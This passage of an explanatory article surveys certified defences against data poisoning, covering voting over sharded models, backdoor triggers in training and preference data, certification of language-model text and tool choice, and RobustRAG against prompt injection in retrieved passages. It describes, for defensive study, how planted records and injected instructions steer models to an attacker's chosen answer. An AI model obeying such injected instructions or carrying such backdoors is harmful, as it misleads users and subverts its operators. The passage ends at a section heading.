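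The damage can still be limited even if the attack never ends. If each report has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the attacker, the average incoming value is at most 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. Because old reports gradually lose their effect, the long-run average of the score cannot exceed 55 either, however the attacker reacts. This limit does not protect the seller at every moment, since three false reports in a row can raise the score from 50 to 63.6.

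Bose and others (2025) calculate limits on this kind of reactive attack in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* and use them to design learning procedures that are harder to manipulate. They work out the method for estimating an average and for classification with two classes, which are both much simpler than training a language model on its users' feedback.

Certificates for a fixed training run cover some reactive attackers. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters at every step and chooses the corruption accordingly. But their proof requires a known corpus in a known order. A system that is still collecting data doesn't yet have a complete corpus, so its certificate also needs an assumption about the honest records it hasn't received.

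## When is an answer guaranteed to be correct and not merely unchanged?

Most of the certificates so far guarantee stability. Guaranteeing correctness also requires an assumption about how the records relate to the world. Learning theory usually assumes that the truth follows some rule in a known class, such as "the alarm is genuine whenever the temperature exceeds a certain value", and that we only have to find out which one.

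### Keeping every rule that could be true

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, by Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma, builds on this assumption. A robustly-reliable learner returns each answer with a level η. The answer is correct if the true rule belongs to the assumed class and at most a fraction η of the records is corrupt. This holds even if an adversary knew the question in advance and aimed every corruption at it.

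For a given budget, the learner takes three steps:

1. For every rule in the class, count the records that disagree with it.
2. Keep the rules whose count is within the budget.
3. If all the remaining rules give the same answer to the new question, return that answer. Otherwise, abstain.

Only corrupt records can disagree with the true rule, so the true rule is always among the rules that remain. If those rules all give the same answer, that answer must be correct.

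Suppose a corpus has ten records, at the points 1 to 10 on a line, with points 1 to 4 labeled "negative" and points 5 to 10 labeled "positive". The assumed class consists of thresholds, which give the answer "negative" below some point and "positive" from that point upward. If at most one record is corrupt, the possible thresholds are those above 3 and up to 6, because any other threshold contradicts at least two labels. For example, a threshold at 3.5 contradicts only the label at 4, and a threshold at 6 contradicts only the label at 5. All the possible thresholds give "negative" up to 3 and "positive" from 6 upward, so the learner certifies those answers and abstains in between.

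It abstains at 4 and 5 despite having records there, because either record might be corrupt. The record at 3 cannot be corrupt, because if the true answer there were "positive", the record at 4 would also be false, which would exceed the budget. If two records may be corrupt, thresholds above 2 and up to 7 remain possible, and the gap widens.

| Records that may be corrupt | Certified "negative" | Certified "positive" |
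|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 | From 6 |
| 2 | Up to 2 | From 7 |
| 3 | Up to 1 | From 8 |
| 4 | Nowhere | From 9 |

The learner finds the largest budget that an answer can withstand by comparing the best rule for each possible answer. At the point 2, some thresholds that answer "negative" fit every record, while any threshold that answers "positive" disagrees with at least three (those at 2, 3 and 4). The answer "negative" is therefore correct if at most two of the ten records are corrupt, which is a level of 0.2. An ordinary training procedure can find the best rule for each answer, provided it always finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. The learner adds enough copies of the new case, all labeled with that answer, that the procedure has to fit them.

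Deletions don't use up this budget, because the true rule still agrees with all the remaining honest records. Deleting records can make the learner abstain more often but can't make a certified answer false. Under the cautious rule for contradictory databases, by contrast, deleting a single warning could make a false claim certain.

If no rule survives the second step, either the class or the budget must be wrong. But a surviving rule doesn't prove that the assumptions are right, because a corpus can fit a threshold perfectly even when the true rule is not a threshold.

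### How much certainty can an attacker remove?

An attacker within the budget can't cause a false certified answer but can cause abstentions. With the original ten records and a budget of one, the learner certifies "negative" at 3. If the attacker changes the label at 4 to "positive", thresholds above 2 and up to 5 remain possible, so the learner must abstain at 3.

No other method could safely do better. Suppose a corpus has "negative" at 3 and "positive" at 4. A single change could have produced it from an honest corpus in which both labels are "negative" or from one in which both are "positive". The true answer at 3 differs between these two, and no method can tell from the records which corpus is the original.

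Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. An input stays certified under every attack with budget η exactly when all the rules that differ from the true one on at most 2η of the clean records agree on its label. The factor is two because an attacker can relabel half of the records on which two rules differ, so that both rules fit equally well. On the line, with a budget of one record, inputs up to 2 and from 7 upward are safe from forced abstention. An operator who sees only the possibly corrupted corpus can identify some of these inputs by checking that all rules that disagree with at most 3η of the records agree on the label. In this example, the operator can identify inputs up to 1 and from 8 upward.

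The size of the certified region depends on the class and on how the inputs are distributed. For linear rules, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and inputs spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, the share that stays certified is at least

1 − π√*d*(2η + ε),

where ε is an allowance for sampling error. With 1 per cent poison, nine dimensions and ε = 0.1 per cent, this is just over 80 per cent. Making ε so small takes on the order of ten million records, leaving out constant factors. In 100 dimensions the formula guarantees only 34 per cent, and above about 230 dimensions it guarantees nothing, although the true region may be larger.

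Computation is another obstacle because nobody has a fast general method for finding the linear rule with the fewest disagreements. Balcan and colleagues do give an efficient learner for malicious noise, where chance selects the records that the adversary controls, if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. It abstains on a share of inputs roughly proportional to η√*d*. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding exactly how many wrong labels a linear classifier's prediction can withstand is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

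Real data rarely follow a simple rule perfectly. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction ν of the honest records, the learner can keep every rule that disagrees with at most η + ν of the corpus. A certified answer may then be false, but only if every rule that is wrong on at most ν of the honest records gives the same false answer. The operator has to supply ν, another number that can't be confirmed from a corrupted corpus.

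### Proofs short enough to check by hand

If at most one record on the line is corrupt, the records at 5 and 6 are enough to prove that the answer at 7 is "positive", because any threshold that made 7 negative would disagree with both. The proof doesn't need the other eight records. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) study how small such a proof can be. They are partly motivated by medicine, where a doctor who doubts a recommended treatment could receive a few past cases that prove the recommendation correct, given the assumptions.

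A short proof can also make the budget unnecessary. If someone checks the records at 5 and 6 and finds both genuine, the answer at 7 is correct no matter how much of the rest of the corpus is false, provided the true rule is a threshold.

The proofs are short only for some classes. For linear rules in *d* dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, *d* records are always enough if none can be corrupt and the whole corpus determines the answer. If *b* records may be corrupt, the worst case requires at least (*b* + 1)*d* records, or 1,100 for 100 dimensions and ten corruptions. Other classes have no short proofs. Suppose we know that exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty, and the corpus has 999 records, each showing that a different component works. The remaining component must be faulty, but the proof requires all 999 records, because leaving out any one would leave two components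 that could be faulty.

### Guarantees for most answers

Gao and colleagues' certifying learners guarantee only stability, but their certificates hold whether or not the true rule belongs to the assumed class. Gao and colleagues instead use the class to prove that most certified answers will also be right.

They show that this is possible for any class that can be learned from clean data, provided the corruption budget grows more slowly than the corpus. Their learner splits the corpus into shards, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. With a million records, it could train 10,000 models on 100 records each, and an attacker who inserts 1,000 records could affect at most a tenth of the models. With 100 million records and 10,000 insertions, it could train 200,000 models on 500 records each, and the attacker could affect at most a twentieth. As the corpus grows, the models improve and the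 attacker can affect a smaller share of them. If the corruption budget is a fixed fraction of the corpus, there is no such general guarantee, and for some classes a targeted attack can make the learner wrong on nearly every question.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable error for a fixed fraction η is proportional to η × *d*, where *d* is now the VC dimension. This measures how flexible a class is, as the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold can make a lower point positive and a higher one negative.

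Hanneke and colleagues' learner also votes over shards, each with about 1/(7η) records. If η is 1 per cent, each model trains on about 14 records and the attacker can affect about a seventh of the models, however large the corpus is. Extra records add models to the vote without making the models better, so the error stops falling. They prove that no learner can improve on this error by more than a constant factor for every kind of data, as long as the error is below 1 per cent.

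The earlier limit for nasty noise, 2η, did not depend on the VC dimension. The limit for targeted attacks does, because the attacker can choose a new attack for each question. Suppose ten rare diseases each account for 1.5 per cent of a corpus, and the majority of records on a disease decides how to treat it. An attacker who may corrupt 1 per cent of the corpus can reverse the majority for any one disease but not for two at once. If the attacker has to act before knowing which patient is the target, 1.5 per cent of patients get the wrong treatment, but an attacker who knows the patient first can target anyone with one of the ten diseases, or 15 per cent of patients.

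The results are worse when even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 records describe identical cases, each equally likely to be truly positive or negative. Any fixed answer is wrong half the time. If the learner predicts the majority label, an attacker who knows the right answer in the next case can make it wrong almost every time by altering about 150 labels, because chance rarely puts the majority further than that from an even split. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any learner that doesn't use randomness, there is some data on which a small attack makes its error at least twice that of the best rule. Their paper left open whether randomness would help, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) takes up that question.

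All of these limits apply to error rates, not particular answers. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes certifying that an individual prediction is correct as a more demanding task.

### When a model can fit anything

A robustly-reliable learner needs a class of rules small enough that those fitting the data agree on some new points. Suppose we allow every possible rule on the line instead of only thresholds. One rule labels every point from 5 upward "positive", and another differs only at 7.5, which it labels "negative". Both fit all ten records, so the learner must abstain at 7.5. The same construction works at every point without a record, so the learner can't answer any new question, even with no corruption. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so for them the guarantee covers almost no new questions.

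Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, restore it by measuring how complicated each rule is. The operator supplies a budget of *b* planted records, and the learner returns an answer with two numbers:

- *c*_low is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives this answer and disagrees with at most *b* records.
- *c*_high is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives a different answer and disagrees with at most *b* records.

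The answer is correct if at most *b* records are planted and the true rule is less complex than *c*_high. If *c*_high is no greater than *c*_low, the learner abstains.

On a line, a rule's complexity can be the number of times its answer changes from left to right. A rule that answers "positive" at 7.5 can fit the ten records with one change. A rule that answers "negative" there needs three, because it has to switch to positive at 5, to negative around 7.5 and back to positive by 8. Even if two records may be planted, no rule with fewer than three changes gives "negative", so "positive" is correct as long as the true rule has fewer than three changes. At 4.5, both answers fit with one change, so the learner abstains.

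Another measure is how close a boundary between answers comes to the new input. If one record may have been planted, 7.5 can be negative only if there is a boundary within 0.5 of it, because there are positive records at both 7 and 8. If 7.5 is positive, the nearest boundary can be as far as 4.5 away. The learner therefore answers "positive", which is correct if the true boundary is more than 0.5 away. This version is fast and works for any number of classes because it only measures distances.

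The operator gives up any protection against genuine exceptions. If the truth turns negative between 7.2 and 7.8, the ten records don't show it, and an operator who has ruled out three changes receives a certificate for a false answer. The same problem arises with a drug that is safe with every food except grapefruit. Limiting complexity means assuming that undocumented exceptions don't exist, and checking the existing records can't reveal that the limit was too low.

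More complicated true rules also require more data. For a rule with *c* changes, certifying all but a fraction ε of inputs takes on the order of (*b* + 1)*c*/ε clean records, provided there is enough data on both sides of each change. With ten changes, a budget of 100 and ε = 5 per cent, that is about 20,000 records before logarithmic factors. The general method must also solve a new optimisation problem for each question. Blum and Saless avoid this for some measures. However, they prove that for one of them, which requires every record to be far from a boundary, implementing the best possible learner is NP-hard with three or more classes.

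Their attacker can only add records, which limits what it can do. On the line, for example, altering one record can force an abstention at 3 or 6, but adding one can't.

Experiments also suggest that flexible models are risky. Gao and colleagues attacked four kinds of model and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two standard ways of regularizing a network during training did not help. A proof that limits complexity relies on an assumption about the world, which a training penalty can't make true.

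### Could a backdoor be a genuine feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that it isn't possible to avoid such assumptions by finding and removing the planted records. They show that, without information about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 400 photographs of foxes in a corpus have a small yellow square in the corner. The square may come from a wildlife charity's cameras, which add it whenever they photograph a fox, or from an attacker who added it to genuine photographs so that a model would call anything with a yellow square a fox. The 400 records are the same in both cases, so any detector that examines only the corpus must give the same result in both. It will either miss the attack or reject the charity's photographs.

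Testing the trained model doesn't reliably reveal poisoning either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor. In one downloaded image classifier, the researchers found a small patch that acted as a trigger although nobody had planted it. A working trigger is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. For safety, it seems right that an operator should repair such a weakness whatever its origin. But this changes the task from detecting an attack to deciding which features a model should use, which requires knowledge from outside the corpus.

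Khaddaj and colleagues respond by explicitly assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the corpus. Under that assumption, they derive a detection method with guarantees, and they report that it also works in practice. The assumption is plausible for an attacker who wants a trigger to work reliably, but it gives no protection against one who settles for a weaker trigger. A clean corpus also has a strongest feature, so the method could flag honest records.

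A correctness certificate avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require identifying the planted records. If the assumed class contains only rules based on the animal itself, no surviving rule can use the yellow square, and the attack fails. If the class also contains rules that use the square, then "anything with a yellow square is a fox" survives alongside rules that ignore it. These rules disagree about a dog with a yellow square, so the learner abstains. That is the right response to the attack, and if the square really was the charity's mark, the only harm is that a question goes unanswered.

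## Can text written by a language model be certified against poisoned training data?

Certificates for classifiers protect an answer chosen from a short list, such as the ten digits. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it, so a single reply depends on many predictions.

Certifying text written by a language model raises two problems. Suppose a vote among models shows that nine corrupted records can't change the tenth token of a reply. The proof holds only if the first nine tokens stay the same. If an attacker can change the third, the models predict the tenth from different preceding text, and the vote no longer applies. The other problem is the number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a certificate that allows no change to the original rules out even harmless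 rewordings.

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker proposed Targeted Partition Aggregation, which they describe as the first algorithm to certify validity, meaning that an attacker cannot make the model produce a chosen harmful output. It builds on Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate shards of the training data vote. In Targeted Partition Aggregation, the models vote on the next token.

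### The cheapest route to a harmful token

Suppose 20 models vote on a token, and X gets 12 votes, Y gets 5 and Z gets 3. In the worst case, one corrupted record changes one model's vote. After three votes change from X to Y, X still leads by 9 to 8. A fourth change puts Y ahead by 9 to 8, so changing the winner takes four altered votes.

If only Z is harmful, the attacker has to change more votes. Changing four votes from X to Z leaves X ahead by 8 to 7, and changing a fifth puts Z ahead by 8 to 7. The gap between the two guarantees can be much wider. If the votes are 9, 8 and 3, with Z last, one change can replace the winner, but making Z win still takes five, or four if Z wins ties.

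In general, an attacker can make the harmful token win with the fewest changed votes by taking votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on. Each vote goes to the harmful token, and the attacker stops when it wins. No other order needs fewer changes, because each change takes a vote from the rival that is currently hardest to beat.

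Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this count seems to contain an error. For Z in the first example it gives 8, which is Z's final number of votes, including the three it already had. The formula is correct when no model votes for the harmful token, but if the experiments used it as printed, some of the published radii are too high.

### From one token to a whole reply

The stability certificates for individual tokens can be chained. If *k* corrupted records can't change the first token, the vote on the second token still follows the same first token, so that token's certificate is valid too. The radius of a passage is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. If 19 tokens each withstand nine changes and one withstands only one, the certificate for all 20 covers one change.

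For validity, the operator must write a harmful sentence, such as "mix bleach with ammonia". The models receive the prompt and the start of that sentence, and the operator calculates how many changes would make them produce its next token. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest result. This is stricter than necessary to rule out the exact sentence, because an attacker must force every token and fails if even one can't be forced. The stricter measure is useful if the reply has already started to go wrong.

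Voting token by token is slow because every model has to wait for the result before continuing. Each model can instead write a phrase of, say, five tokens, and each distinct phrase counts as one candidate. This requires a fifth as many rounds of voting when certifying validity, but small differences in wording split the vote. If eight of 20 models write the same phrase and the other 12 each write a different one, changing five votes is enough to make any phrase win, compared with 11 if all 20 had agreed.

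Ghitu and Wicker found that phrases later in a reply were often more robust than earlier ones. The models tended to end up giving the same standard reply or refusing to answer, especially when each was trained on little data. A large radius can therefore mean that the models agree because their replies contain little information.

The certificate for conversations assumes that an attack must keep working over several turns. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after receiving dangerous advice, the attacker has to corrupt the second answer too. Ghitu and Wicker therefore use an optimisation program to calculate a collective certificate for all the answers. This is a reasonable model of persuasion, but it does not fit attacks that can succeed in one turn, such as a transfer to the wrong bank account.

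### Certifying an agent's choice of tool

An agent that can call external tools is a good candidate for certification because it has a limited number of possible actions. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each shard. They then calculated how many changes to the examples might make the ensemble of copies call a different tool.

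| Training | Correct tool | Median radius | Time per answer on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning throughout the model | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| Fine-tuning in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | About 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 models. Taken at face value, it means that in at least half of the test cases, nearly all the models chose the same tool. The radius is the smallest number of changes with which an attack might succeed, so the proof covers up to 248 changes, or 124 replacements if each replacement counts as two.

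Agreement doesn't make a call right, and a third of the calls were wrong.

Running the 500 models on separate processors could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but each answer would still require running all 500. Training them is less demanding and took under two hours on one processor, including setting up the ensemble.

### How quickly the guarantee fades

Free text is harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They split the data into 20 shards and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The table gives the average number of tokens, counted from the start of a reply, that the certificates cover. The stability figures use a Run-Off Election, which did better than a single vote.

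| Model | Guarantee | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-1B | Validity | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | Validity | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

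Against one change, the stability certificate covers only about eight tokens, which is often less than a sentence. It covers about one token against nine changes, which is about the most that 20 models can withstand. The first token can still decide whether a model refuses a dangerous request, for example by being "Sorry" rather than "Sure". With the run-off, the share of prompts whose first token was certified fell from 100 per cent against one change to between 42 and 62 per cent against nine.

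The validity certificates reach further because they rule out only one harmful reply for each prompt. They also account for replies that have already begun harmfully, by testing each token after giving the models the harmful tokens that precede it.

The collective certificate produced much larger figures, certifying at least 21 tokens as valid against nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker calculated these figures over batches of 100 separate prompts, although they present the method as one for conversations. If an attacker cares about only one prompt, they can use all nine changes on it, and then only the individual certificate matters. As printed, the optimisation problem also restricts the attacker to models that already vote for the harmful answer, the reverse of what the proof describes. These results therefore deserve more caution than the others.

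Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. But the two experiments also differ in task, model and number of shards, so they can't establish that the training method caused the difference in security.

### Protection beyond the certificate

In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10 per cent of the preference data so that ending a prompt with "What do you think?" would make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the target appeared than in a clean model's answers. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. It ranged from 1.3 to 48.9 per cent for single models and was at most 5.7 per cent for the ensembles.

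No certificate explains this improvement. With a tenth of the data poisoned, every shard almost certainly contains poison, so in the worst case the attacker controls every vote. Part of the improvement may come from training each of the 20 models for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. A model trained for fewer steps may learn less of the backdoor, and perhaps less of the intended behaviour too.

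### What happens when the models choose at random?

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be picked, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks it. Ghitu and Wicker used temperatures of 0.25 and 0.15 for their preference certificates and did not mention fixing the random seeds.

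Randomness makes it harder to define what the certificate guarantees. Suppose each of 20 models independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing X, a 25 per cent chance of choosing Y and a 15 per cent chance of choosing Z. The average vote is 12 to 5 to 3, but X's lead over Y varies by about four votes between runs. The lead is smaller than 7 in nearly half of all runs, and in about one in 20 X doesn't lead at all, so the answer can change even without an attack.

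The proof works if every model trained on clean records repeats its vote exactly, which requires a temperature of zero or fixed seeds. It then certifies only one particular run, not a new one that a user gets by pressing "regenerate".

Another option is to certify probabilities. Rose and Oprea define a classifier's prediction as an average over all the randomness in training, so their certificate concerns which answer is most probable. Averaging the 20 models' probabilities before choosing each token could give a similar guarantee for text. Each corrupted shard could then raise the probability of a harmful token by at most five percentage points. If that probability started at 0.1 per cent, two corrupted shards could raise it to at most 10.1 per cent. The token could still be chosen, and the risk adds up over a long reply.

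### One harmful sentence and its paraphrases

The validity results in the table exclude one fixed reply per prompt, so the attacker might still be able to produce the same advice in other words. For example, excluding "mix bleach with ammonia" does not exclude "combine ammonia and bleach". An operator can handle a single token by listing the harmful options and taking the smallest of their radii, but for sentences the list soon becomes unmanageable. A sentence with three interchangeable wordings in each of five places already has 243 versions.

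A method from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoids listing harmful texts. The operator specifies how many of the models, *s*, are assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write a complete reply.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have written that reply.
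3. Average the *s* smallest of these probabilities, and divide the result by the average over all the models. Accept the reply with that probability.
4. If no reply has passed after *R* attempts, abstain.

A reply that only a corrupted model would write is unlikely to pass the third step, because the other models give it a very low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average probability across the *s* safest models. This bound holds for every set of unsafe replies, so it covers every paraphrase, and it allows for random choice.

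Training each model on a separate shard of the data can turn the method into a certificate against poisoned records, which it is not by itself. If 20 models train on separate shards and at most five records are corrupt, at least 15 models are unaffected. If those 15 have an average probability of one in a million of giving an unsafe reply, and *R* is 10, the combined system's probability is at most one in 100,000. The operator still needs evidence that the unaffected models are that safe.

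The system abstains more often when the models overlap less. Their overlap is the average of the 15 lowest probabilities for each reply, added up over all replies. With *R* = 10, the system abstains on about 3 per cent of prompts if the overlap is 0.3, and on 99 per cent if it is 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since there are so many ways to write a long answer.

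In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two models to end every answer with a joke, but taught one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling on complete replies abstained on every request. They had more success combining the models token by token, giving each token the lower of the two probabilities the models assigned to it. A new model trained on the combined text ended 301 of 320 replies with a joke and never used either prefix.

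Narang and colleagues' approach also avoids running an ensemble for every query, because only the final model answers users, but they tested it only by experiment. The final model could be certified if every reply in its training data were certified as stable and the prompts were trustworthy, since no permitted attack would then change that data. Certificates that cover eight tokens fall far short of certifying every reply.

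Agreement between models also depends on wording. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the token-by-token method kept the joke in only 5 of 128 replies. After Narang and colleagues changed the method to count similar continuations as support for each other, it kept the joke in 111. A separate model judged which continuations were similar, so any proof based on this version would also depend on that model being trustworthy.

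### The pretrained model is taken as given

All of Ghitu and Wicker's certificates concern fine-tuning or preference data. The models in each ensemble start as copies of one pretrained model, and the proof assumes that the attacker hasn't altered it. If the pretrained model contains a backdoor, every copy inherits it. All 500 models might then vote for a malicious command, and the certificate would give that command the largest possible radius. This concern is realistic, since the pretraining backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived three further stages of clean training.

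To cover pretraining, the operator would have to pretrain a separate model on each shard. Under the margin rule, withstanding 250 changed votes requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. If replacing one document can affect two shards, withstanding 250 replacements requires at least 1,001 models.

Dividing the 260-billion-token corpus from the 250-document study among 501 models leaves each with about 0.5 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on the whole corpus. The main obstacle is a shortage of text rather than computing power, since training all 501 small models would take about a 500th of the computation needed for the large one. Giving each model enough text for 600 million parameters would take 6 trillion tokens, and 13 billion parameters would take 130 trillion.

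This calculation assumes that one planted document can take complete control of a model, which is far too pessimistic if the attack resembles the known ones. Calculating how much corruption each model can withstand, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do for classifiers, could greatly reduce the number of shards needed. If we could prove that changing any model's vote takes at least 50 planted documents, then 250 documents could change only five votes, and 11 unanimous models would be enough. Each would train on about 24 billion tokens, enough for 1.2 billion parameters. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues' proofs cover only wrong labels, not planted documents.

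### Other guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not closed this gap. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives certificates for small image classifiers. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) come closer to language models in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, which studies attackers who swap the preferred and rejected answers in up to *K* of *N* pairs.

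Their proofs use a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. In this model, swapping a pair shifts its gradient by a fixed amount, so the operator can calculate each pair's possible influence before training. One of their methods removes the *K* pairs with the most influence. If *s*ⱼ is the *j*th largest influence, the resulting gradient differs from the one for the full, clean data by at most

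[*K* × *s*_(K+1) + (*s*₁ + … + *s*_K)]/*N* + *K* × *s*_(K+1)/(*N* − *K*).

The first term limits the bias from removing good data, and the second limits the effect of any swapped pairs that remain. By the same reasoning, the error without removal is at most (*s*₁ + … + *s*_K)/*N*, which is smaller. Removal therefore improves the guarantee only if the actual bias is well below its limit, as it would be if the removed pairs resembled the rest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. The theorem also limits how far the whole model can move, assuming training stays within a bounded region, and doesn't certify any particular reply.

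A more abstract line of research treats a language as a set of valid strings and studies when a learner can produce new ones. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) defines a certificate as a guarantee that everything the learner can now produce is valid in every candidate language consistent with its examples. The certificate shows that the learner has seen enough data, but it doesn't protect against corruption, because one false example can make the true language inconsistent with the data. The certificate then doesn't guarantee that the learner's output is valid in the true language.

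*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) allows false examples and proves that a learner can eventually produce only valid new strings, for every countable collection of candidate languages, if and only if the corrupted fraction of the examples tends to zero. A fixed number of planted documents in an ever-growing corpus meets that condition, but a constant 1 per cent does not. The theorem gives no bound on how many examples the learner needs, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a model trained on 260 billion tokens has reached that point.

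## Can a system that retrieves documents certify its answers?

A language model learns nothing new once its training ends, so many systems let the model look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever such as a search engine picks the passages, often about ten, that seem most relevant to a question. The model then reads the question and the passages and writes an answer. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search work this way.

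Retrieved passages are in one respect easier to certify than training data, because a system can separate the influence of ten passages by asking the same model ten short questions. Separating the influence of training records requires training a model on each shard.

### Why one passage can be enough

A typical retrieval system puts all the passages into one prompt, so every word of the answer can depend on every passage. A planted passage might state a falsehood, for example that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. It might also use an attack called prompt injection, which means including an instruction to ignore everything else. Nothing limits how much weight the model gives to the falsehood or the instruction.

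In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of corrupting one of ten retrieved passages. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, an injected instruction cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 61 per cent to 1 per cent. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97 per cent of the time.

The RobustRAG defence has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one answer. The attacker may place up to *k*′ passages among the *k* retrieved, with any content and at any rank. These push out the lowest-ranked honest passages, so the proof relies only on the *k* − *k*′ honest passages that remain.

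For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. If one passage in ten is corrupt, nine uncorrupted votes remain, and the leading answer among them is safe if it leads by at least two votes. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG has two ways of combining such answers.

### Counting keywords

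The first method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage alone, and discard any reply of "I don't know".
2. Extract the keywords from each remaining answer, and count how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't increase its count.
3. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set it at a fifth of the number of remaining answers, with a maximum of three.
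4. Give the model the question and the kept keywords, without the passages, and ask for a final answer.

Suppose someone asks which mountain is highest, and nine uncorrupted passages each produce an answer. One planted passage produces a tenth answer, so the threshold is two.

| Keyword | Honest answers that contain it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everest | 7 | Always kept |
| Nepal | 2 | Always kept |
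| Himalayas | 1 | Attacker decides |
| K2 | 1 | Attacker decides |
| Fuji | 0 | Never kept |

The attacker can push "Himalayas" or "K2" over the threshold by adding one mention, but can raise "Fuji" to only one mention in total. Although the planted passage could contain anything, only four keyword lists are possible: with "Himalayas", with "K2", with both, or with neither. The operator runs the model on all four and takes the worst answer as the guarantee. If every answer names Everest, the attack cannot succeed, but if the list with "K2" leads the model to answer "K2", there is no certificate. The number of lists doubles with each keyword the attacker controls, so Xiang and colleagues count certification as failed when there are too many lists to check, for example when the attacker controls more than 15 keywords.

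The "never kept" group disappears when few passages are relevant. With four honest answers and one planted answer, the threshold is one, so the attacker can insert any word. The procedure as printed doesn't treat this case as a failure. Unless the code behind the experiments does, some of the published certificates could be wrong.

### Adding up probabilities

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so the second method builds the answer one token at a time. The model calculates the probability of every next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. A single passage can contribute at most 1 to a token's total. If the top token's total beats the runner-up's by more than η, the system writes that token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, a choice the attacker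 can't affect.

With η = 4 and one planted passage, the lead among the honest passages determines what can happen:

- If the lead is above 5, the system always writes the leading token.
- If it is above 3 and at most 5, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the model's own choice.
- If it is above 0 and at most 3, the system always writes the model's own choice.

Whenever the attacker has a choice, the certificate has to cover both possible continuations. These continuations form a tree of possible texts, and the guaranteed quality is that of the worst text in the tree.

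### What 38 per cent certified accuracy means

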